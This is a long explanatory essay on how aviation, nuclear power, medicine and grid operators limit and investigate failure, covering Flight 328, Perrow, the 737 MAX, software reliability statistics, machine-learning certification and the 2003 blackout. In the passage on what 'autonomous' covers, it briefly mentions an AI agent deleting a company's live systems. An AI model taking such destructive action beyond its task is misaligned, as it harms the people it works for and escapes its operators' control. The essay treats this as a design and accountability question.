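# How safety-critical industries limit, investigate and assign responsibility for failure, and what autonomous systems have adopted

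## Why do some industries plan for failure?

In safety-critical industries, such as aviation, nuclear power, electricity supply, medicine and finance, a failure can kill people or cause very large losses. Engineers and regulators in these fields try to prevent failures, but they assume some will still happen because metal cracks, software contains errors and tired people misread instruments. So they decide beforehand how to limit the damage, what to record, what the people on the spot should do, and how to learn from the event. Researchers and lawmakers have since begun to apply some of these practices to autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

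### A contained failure

On 20 February 2021, United Airlines Flight 328, a Boeing 777 with 239 people aboard, was climbing out of Denver when a blade broke off the fan at the front of its right engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) describes what followed. The case around the fan contained the fragments, but the engine's outer covers tore away and fell across about 40 acres of a Denver suburb, hitting a house and a vehicle. The engine also caught fire. The crew worked through their checklists and landed 24 minutes after take-off. No one on board or on the ground was injured.

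Five practices shaped that outcome and what followed. Designers had limited the damage one broken blade could do by putting a Kevlar belt around the fan to stop fragments and making the aircraft able to fly on its other engine. Investigators had evidence, including the flight recorders and stored images from the blade's last inspection. The pilots had a procedure, the engine fire checklist. The NTSB then turned to causal attribution, which means establishing which component, decision or condition produced a failure, and found a fatigue crack. In 2016 an inspector had seen faint marks close to where the crack began and put them down to camera noise or loose grit. The rules required a second test or a team review, but the NTSB found no record of either. When another United 777 lost a blade in 2018, reviewers re-examined the 2016 images and passed the blade again. Assigning responsibility, which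 means deciding who must pay, repair or face sanctions, is a separate practice that the NTSB by law leaves to others.

The last step was to improve inspections. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded the affected 777s until their fan blades had been reinspected. The interval between thermal inspections fell from 6,500 flights to 1,000, and inspectors now also test the blades with ultrasound every 275 flights. By January 2023, inspections had confirmed cracks in seventeen blades, nine of them after ultrasonic testing began.

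The aircraft landed safely, but several of its protections failed or nearly failed. A fragment cut or tore every layer of the Kevlar belt before stopping. Both fire extinguishers discharged, but the fire kept burning. A valve that should have cut off hydraulic fluid stayed open, and part of the engine housing burned through in six to nine minutes, although the certification standard required it to last fifteen.

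*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are at their worst. An engine running with a cracked blade is a hazard even if the blade holds. An incident is either an accident, which caused harm, or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. US aviation rules define "accident" more narrowly, as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, so the NTSB classified Flight 328 as an incident even though a house was damaged.

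The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of an event by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $1,000. Regulators seldom treat the two as equal, and in aviation the tolerable probability falls as the severity rises.

### Normal accidents

Researchers disagree about whether such planning can work for every technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that for some it cannot. He examined the 1979 accident in Pennsylvania, in which a relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped and the reactor core was badly damaged. The valve had failed before, and the plant had added an indicator in the control room, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so it read "closed" while the valve was open. No instrument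 directly measured the water level in the core. The operators could see pressure rising in one vessel, which they had been trained not to overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water and made the accident worse. Operators at a plant in Ohio had done the same eighteen months earlier, and a memo warning about it had stalled inside the company that built both reactors.

Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning one that the system's structure makes bound to happen eventually. It results from interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so a disturbance spreads from one to the next before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen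 or thirty in rival designs. When a system has both properties, small faults combine faster than people can understand them, and better training or equipment helps only slightly.

He also wrote that the United States had had at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents before Three Mile Island, and he predicted about sixteen more in the next five years. Reactors would run for a combined 400 years in that time, so he was predicting about one for every 25 years of reactor operation.

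### The organisations that rarely fail

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for exceptions to Perrow's view. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, they accepted that theory and experience both supported it, but described a few organisations that did complex and dangerous work every day with very little error: the grid managers of Pacific Gas & Electric, US air traffic control, and flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers. Later researchers condensed the findings into five traits, which are listed in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018). Staff study every near miss and treat a long period without one as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They keep several interpretations of an odd event open. A small group always knows the full state of current operations. Teams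 practise improvising. And anyone may raise an alarm and halt the work.

Perrow's theory contains a dilemma about who should make decisions. Leaving them to people on the spot loosens coupling but adds complexity, while central control reduces complexity but tightens coupling (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*). High-reliability organisations seem to avoid this dilemma by centralising goals and culture and leaving decisions to the front line.

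The evidence that planning for failure works is limited. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. This is a large fall, but the figures are counts rather than rates per flight, and the Navy also introduced better flight decks and landing aids. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the units that the Berkeley group studied as subunits of larger organisations, so a safe flight deck is weak evidence about a whole navy.

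Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) raise a more damaging objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, that the Berkeley cases were never tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Even the lowest-ranking sailor, whose authority is famous, can call off a landing but cannot order one. If that is right, the Berkeley studies support Perrow and also suggest a remedy, which is to build slack into the design.

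### Layers and whole systems

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm normally occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers left in the system earlier. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces the image's ten years of development and John Wreathall's direct influence on it.

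Three defences that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail together only once in a million times if their failures are independent, but often they are not. Dulac and colleagues cite a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in every engine because mechanics had left the same small seals off all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

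Leveson goes further and holds that safety belongs to the whole system, including its managers and regulators, so nobody can establish it by inspecting parts. A valve can be reliable on its own, but whether it is safe depends on the system around it. The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though nothing had broken. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the probe was still above the surface. More reliable parts or spares would not have prevented the loss.

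Investigators working from these theories would look for different things on Flight 328:

- **Perrow:** interactions. The broken blade shook the engine so violently that the bolts of one joint failed. Hot gas escaped through the gap, and the gearbox, having lost its support, swung and cracked a fuel heater. One joint had supplied both the fuel and the flame. That is a small normal accident inside the engine, but at the level of the aircraft it was what Perrow calls a discrete accident, which backups and isolation can contain.
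- **The Berkeley group:** the inspection shop, and why both the inspector in 2016 and the reviewers in 2018 settled for the comfortable reading of an ambiguous image.
- **Reason:** the holes in each layer. The inspector's decision was an active failure. The latent conditions include the long inspection interval, a lubricant that fouled the hydraulic valve's motor, and contamination that probably entered the blade during manufacture in 1994.
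- **Leveson:** a constraint that nobody enforced. The engine's covers must stay on after a blade breaks, and the certification tests appeared to show that they would. But the tests used an inlet with an aluminium bulkhead, while the inlet on the aircraft had a carbon-fibre one that could not absorb the load in the same way.

The NTSB's findings cover the missed marks, the inspection interval, the failed joint and the testing of the inlet, so its investigators drew on most of these.

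### Can a safeguard cause an accident?

Perrow claims that normal accidents increase with complexity, "including the complexity added by the safety features". The added indicator at Three Mile Island misled the operators. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, as Dulac and colleagues recount, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. The updated edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. A backup can also make people take more risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers were reassured by a second seal, which then failed along with the first. On Flight 328, the fire warning stopped shortly before landing, probably because heat had destroyed the detector. With more time to react, a crew might have concluded that the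 fire was out.

These cases prove that safeguards can cause or worsen accidents, but not that they do so on balance, because accident files omit the occasions when a safeguard worked. Dulac and colleagues add that Perrow was thinking mainly of redundancy, meaning spare parts and duplicate checks. Other safeguards make a system simpler, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or shaping connectors so that the wrong two will not fit together. A shipbuilder can also provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking.

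Perrow's theory would be weakened if a system stayed complex and tightly coupled, gained safeguards year after year, and had steadily fewer accidents per hour of use. Commercial aviation is the obvious candidate. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that 2017 was the first year of the jet age without a death in a passenger jet crash, and gives part of the credit to the NTSB's practice of learning from each accident. A defender of Perrow can answer that aviation must then be loosely coupled, as Dulac and colleagues say of air traffic control. That answer is fair only if someone measured the coupling before counting the accidents, because otherwise no safety record could refute the theory. Perrow's 1981 forecast was easier to refute, although he didn't define "near accidents", so people could still dispute whether it came true.

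Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that the inevitability of accidents may have no practical importance. If accidents arrive at a steady average rate r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT), which approaches certainty as T grows for any r above zero. At Perrow's forecast rate of one per 25 reactor-years, a reactor that runs for 40 years has an 80% chance of at least one serious accident or near accident. At one per 10,000 years, the chance is 0.4%. An accident is inevitable in the long run at either rate, but only the first rate should worry people who live nearby. The debate should therefore be about the rate, which can gradually rise as staff drift away from written procedure during a long period without trouble.

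### What "autonomous" covers

The word "autonomous" covers machines with little in common. Dobbe, following Leveson, says that any controller, human or software, must meet four conditions. It needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process behaves. Accidents often begin when the model doesn't match the process. These conditions are useful for comparing four systems. The last is the AI agent, an autonomous system that is built on an AI model and uses software tools to complete tasks.

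| System | Goal | Can act on | Can observe | Where its model may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft autopilot | Hold a height, heading or route | Control surfaces, sometimes thrust | Speed, height, position | A faulty sensor |
| Trading program | Fill orders or earn a profit within limits | Orders on an exchange | Prices and other orders | Other programs reacting to its trades |
| Driverless car | Reach a destination without a collision | Steering, brakes, power | Cameras and other sensors | Unusual objects and unpredictable people |
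| AI agent | A task, often stated in ordinary language | Whatever its tools and permissions reach: files, code, messages, payments | Mostly what its tools return | What the user meant, and what else an action will change |

An autopilot's designers can list everything it can do, but what an AI agent can do depends on the permissions someone gave it, perhaps hastily. For this reason, an essay on AIhub objects to explaining failures as "autonomous behaviour". When an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and calling its behaviour "autonomous" obscures those decisions. Dobbe's example of the 2016 crash of a Tesla in Florida also shows the role of design decisions. The driver-assistance system, which the driver was supposed to supervise, did not brake for a truck crossing the road. The NTSB found that the system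 was not designed to recognise such a truck, and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

Most recorded AI failures are accidents of some sort. Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database. That is one reason to apply accident theory to AI, and two researchers did so in 2018, from opposite sides of the debate.

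Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, sided with Perrow. He argued that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation because they are opaque, often connected to large networks, and too fast for a supervisor to intervene. Operators may not know what a near miss would look like, so they lack the warnings that other industries learn from. He allowed exceptions where a slow human institution acts on the program's output, as in criminal sentencing, because this leaves time to catch errors. Competition increases the risk, especially in war. His remedies include looser coupling, limits on speed and autonomy outside the intended setting, and varied designs, so that one flaw does not disable every system at once. Maas argued by analogy, gave no accident rates, and called his remedies largely speculative.

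Dietterich drew on the high-reliability research to argue that people and AI systems should form a single high-reliability organisation. He opposed using AI where the people around it could not reach that standard, and gave face recognition as an example. Over 15 deployments by the South Wales Police, it picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were wrong. A police force might cope with that error rate if it had time to check each alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect with the same software in a body camera could not. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence and inattention, and to have the power to halt operations. On Maas's account, such a monitor is another interacting part that can fail unnoticed, and it may encourage operators to take more risks.

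## How rare must a failure be, and can that be shown?

If accidents are to be judged by their rate, a regulator has to decide what rate is low enough and how a manufacturer can show that a new aircraft achieves it. Aviation authorities have answered the first question with numbers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives them for large airliners, in terms that match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

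### Severity classes

Engineers take each of the aircraft's functions, such as braking or measuring airspeed, and ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They call the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft and the people aboard a failure condition, and grade it by severity. The grade determines how often the condition may occur, as an average per flight hour, and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop any software behind the function, on a scale from E to A.

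| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
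| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Suppose an aircraft would be lost only if a pump failed after its backup had failed unnoticed. Designers must eliminate such hidden failures where they can. Otherwise, one accepted method is to multiply the backup's failure rate by the time a failure could stay hidden, and keep the result to no more than one in a thousand. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check at least every 100 hours. If the main pump fails once in a million hours, and the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion per hour.

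The FAA's probability limits are less precise than they look. Data on component failures are rough, so for the two strictest limits the FAA accepts a calculated probability up to about three times the limit. However, it won't accept a low calculated probability alone if experience shows that the failure condition can happen.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all such faults together. Adding up every possible catastrophe to check it against that ceiling was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

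10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept its values. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation and adds that EASA plans to apply the figure to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

The first two inputs were estimates, and the last was an assumption made to keep the work manageable. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have one systems accident per million hours, ten times the intended maximum rate. The limit also doesn't quite meet the rule's definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the event in the whole service life of an aircraft type. If a popular type flies 200 million hours, a single condition at the limit has an 18% chance of occurring at least once.

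The FAA replies that the numbers were never accident targets, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. That safety record is good evidence for the whole method, including the engineering judgement and the backup systems, but weak evidence that 10⁻⁹ is the right number.

### No single failure

Aircraft designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer can't justify a design in which one broken bolt would bring down the aircraft, even if it calculates that the bolt breaks only once in ten billion hours.

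The rule also covers common causes, because the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The missing seals on all three engines of the airliner Dulac and colleagues describe would count as one failure. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't let applicants use probabilities to make that case. Other regulations cover some hazards that this rule leaves out, including bursting engine rotors and jammed flight controls.

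### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Metal fatigues and electronic parts burn out at rates that engineers can measure, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Testers can find the mistakes in a simple device by trying every state. The FAA accepts that for complex systems this is either impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many.

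Regulators therefore ask for development assurance, planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. DO-178C, the industry standard for software, sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the developers must check much of the work.

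Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion, so the case for the levels rests on their record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software departed from its specification. It traces software-related accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers missed a hazard or wrote requirements that failed to control it. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in the same way, with software that did what its specification required.

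### Three billion hours

A manufacturer might try to avoid these judgements by running the software until everyone was satisfied. The statistics rule that out. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of running n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Testers who see no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given them less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives

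λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Establishing an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is 342,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running day and night. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. The test conditions must also match real operation, including the rare situations in which a hidden mistake would cause a failure.

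NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined models that extrapolate reliability from the falling rate at which testers find bugs. These models don't help, because they need data on the last few errors in a very reliable program, and finding those errors takes far too long.

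Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who starts with no view of the failure rate and sees a system run for n hours without failure should put the chance of another t hours without failure at n/(n + t). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only one half. Anyone who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a few thousand hours of testing must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

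### Can other evidence close the gap?

Redundancy solves this problem only if almost none of the failures have a common cause. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers could support that rate for each program with 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on 100 machines. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But if just 1% of the failures had a common cause, both would fail together about once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the allowed rate.

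In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written separately from one specification, ran each on a million inputs, and found that programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and separate teams make similar mistakes. Two programs may still be more reliable than one, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can establish how much more reliable without the testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

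A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input rather than a sample, but it can't show that the specification is right. If Bloomfield and Rushby are correct about where accidents originate, proof strengthens the step from specification to program, which was already working.

Service history is more realistic evidence than laboratory testing, and the FAA accepts it for systems closely similar to ones already flying. But it accumulates slowly. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to log three billion hours. The applicant must also justify the claim of similarity, and a new system has no service history when the regulator must decide whether to approve it.

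The more promising reply is to accept that the conclusion depends mostly on prior belief, and to try to justify that belief. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo began with the probability that a program contains no relevant fault. If the quality of the development gives assessors 90% confidence that it contains none, then after n failure-free hours the chance of another n without failure is at least 97%, even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty program would fail. An observer with no prior view could claim only 50%.

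This fits the practice of careful developers, who try to remove errors rather than make them rare. It also supports watching a fleet closely while it is small. But testing can't confirm the 90%, and 97% over the next n hours is a much weaker claim than one failure in a billion. Engineers still argue that they have met the limit in the rule, using calculation for the hardware and judgement for nearly everything else.

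### The Boeing 737 MAX

That judgement was wrong about the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to raise the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was already steep. Boeing added a flight-control function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave an angle about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

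Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition. A major condition is allowed to occur once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it, so Boeing could let MCAS rely on one angle sensor at a time although the aircraft carried two. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the same rules would have forbidden that design. Bloomfield and Rushby call the case typical but egregious, because the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor.

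The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and counter it by trimming the aircraft or cutting power to the tail's motor. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had moved the tail but had not reproduced the false sensor reading. On both accident flights, that reading also set off alerts about airspeed and altitude and a stall warning that shook the control column, none of which the test pilots had faced. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

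Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The company first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it.

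After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and it stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States. The revised flight-control software, MCAS, compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts once each time the angle rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

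A law Congress passed in 2020 requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical information when they apply for a new or amended aircraft type, and the FAA's *N 8110.120* explains how to mark it. Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew must verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can act in time, and must also consider what happens if they don't.

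These changes address the mistakes Boeing made but leave the basic method in place. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilot error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, an analysis may treat the pilots' response as successful, so it doesn't distinguish a crew that succeeds 99 times in 100 from one that never fails.

### Machine learning in aircraft

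DO-178C depends on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, which is used to adjust numbers called weights, and no one can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The usual measures of test coverage also stop being useful, because almost any input exercises the whole network. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that such systems can't rely on traditional design assurance.

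SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have drafted a partial replacement, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it where a model could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition that requires a higher level. In August 2025 the drafters were working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. They planned to cover other techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

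The ceiling at level C keeps the required failure rates practical to test. Developers can support the limit for a major condition, one failure per 100,000 hours, with about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet or a good simulator can supply. A catastrophic condition would require 10,000 times as many. But the ceiling depends on a sound hazard analysis. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as major, so a machine-learning version with the same classification could have fallen within the draft standard.

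EASA is writing its own regulations. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, responds to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA hopes the proposal will eventually serve every part of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), and in September the agency had still not replied to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular activities.

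For a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) described four levels of AI according to the role left to people:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person who decides.
- **Level 2:** it acts while a person oversees it.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

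These levels measure how much authority the system has. Severity is assessed separately, as it is for ordinary equipment, so an assistant that only gives advice may still need strong evidence if bad advice could cause an accident. Developers must also define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to work, and show that their training and test data represent it. Requirements are lighter when someone else checks the result, and a tool may need no qualification if its output is fully and independently checked. It does need qualification if people rely on that output unchecked.

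EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed rules would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people can't override. Technical guidance is further along, and a draft that EASA (2026) released in June already covers reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no human user present. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers AI systems unsuitable for those settings if nobody can trace their decisions.

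According to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, the FAA prefers to build its policy from individual applications. One specialist quoted there argues that regulators should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That is reasonable when failures don't have to be extremely rare. When the permitted failure rate is one in a billion, observed behaviour can't provide the evidence, so regulators have to look at how the developers built the system.

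US researchers have explored an alternative called Overarching Properties. The applicant argues directly that the engineers defined the right behaviour, that the system produces it in all foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The applicant doesn't have to trace each neural network weight to a requirement, but still needs convincing evidence for every part of the argument.

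The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where others will use it, and so can't do the hazard analysis. Whoever builds the application has to do it instead, but may know little about how the model behaves.

### When the model changes

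An approval covers a particular design. If a manufacturer modifies that design, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still holds or a new programme of tests and evidence. EASA's proposal follows the same principle by not allowing a certified model to keep learning in service. Developers retrain it elsewhere, introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change, and monitor its performance afterwards.

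With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions an edit affects and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, so a tester can't safely assume that any part of its behaviour has stayed the same. For example, a model that gets better at recognising runways in fog may get worse at recognising them at dusk.

The old version's failure-free hours also can't count toward the new one until someone shows that the two behave alike in the situations that matter. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 250 hours a month and their operator installs a new model every month, each version gathers 250,000 hours before the next one replaces it. With no failures, that supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.2 in 100,000 hours, slightly above the limit for a major failure condition. More months of flying won't lower that bound unless the operator updates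 the model less often or can justify carrying evidence over from one version to the next.

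## How do power grids and markets stop one failure from spreading?

Power lines and generators fail far too often to meet a standard of one failure in a billion hours, so grid operators concentrate on preventing cascades, in which each failure overloads the next part or gives it false information. Financial exchanges have a similar problem when falling prices force some investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. Both industries rely on bounded consequences, meaning limits set in advance on how much harm one failure can do.

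### The N-1 rule

Electricity flows along every path between generators and customers, and operators have few ways to steer it. When a line fails, the other lines take up its share almost at once, so they need spare capacity beforehand. The N-1 rule therefore requires a power grid to keep working after losing any single component.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). Together they could carry 300 MW, but if one failed, the other two would have to carry 150 MW each. The N-1 rule therefore limits their combined load to 200 MW. Each line then normally carries about 67 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 100 MW each.

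After that failure the safe total drops again, to 100 MW, because one line must now be able to replace the other. North American operators had at most 30 minutes to get down to the new limit under the rules described in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. They can, for example, start a generator inside the city or disconnect some customers. In a few places, such as dense cities or routes where one lightning strike could hit two lines, operators prepare for two simultaneous losses.

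The 30-minute window carries a reasonable risk if failures are independent. If each line fails once a year, the chance that either of the other two fails within half an hour of the first is about one in 8,800. A common cause, such as a heatwave or a badly chosen setting, can make that chance far higher.

### Relays and load shedding

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a switch within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. This protects the equipment, but the rest of the grid loses the use of it, just as if it had burned out. A relay that is too sensitive can therefore spread a failure.

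Load shedding means cutting off some customers to save the supply to the rest. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, keeping the grid's frequency at 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. Very low frequency can damage turbines, so their relays disconnect them, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, other relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe. Operators can also order cuts.

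Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021, when freezing weather shut down many of its power stations. According to the joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and the grid standards body, NERC, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected. The grid operator prevented a total blackout by ordering power cuts that reached 20,000 MW, the largest such order in US history. But utilities couldn't rotate the cuts among enough neighbourhoods, and some homes had no heating for days. At least 210 people died during the emergency.

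### The 2003 North American blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It began in northern Ohio, in the area run by the utility FirstEnergy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails, and the operators don't notice |
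| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects, while carrying 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third does the same at 93% |
| From 15:39 | Smaller lines overload and fail one after another |
| 16:05 | A relay disconnects the overloaded Sammis–Star line |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over, with more than 500 generators disconnected |

The first three lines to fail were all carrying loads within their ratings. Power lines sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. The ratings for all three lines were therefore wrong, as were the N-1 calculations based on them. The Task Force called inadequate tree trimming the common cause of these failures.

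After the first failure, FirstEnergy should have prepared the grid for another within 30 minutes. The second came 26 minutes later, so even operators who met that limit might have been too late for it, though they would have been in time for the third. But without alarms, FirstEnergy's operators didn't understand what was happening, and the regional coordinator that should have helped them was working with outdated data.

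A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line because it responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. Investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about 2% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no adequate automatic system for making such cuts when voltage fell, and its staff didn't order any.

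Most of Québec kept its power because it exchanges electricity with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which transmit disturbances less readily. Perrow's theory recommends this kind of looser coupling. The drawback is that these links don't automatically provide help when a neighbour suddenly loses a generator.

The most important of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Later standards covered tree clearance and required relays to tolerate temporary overloads. The Task Force also wanted to protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, since an operator who fears punishment may wait too long to do so.

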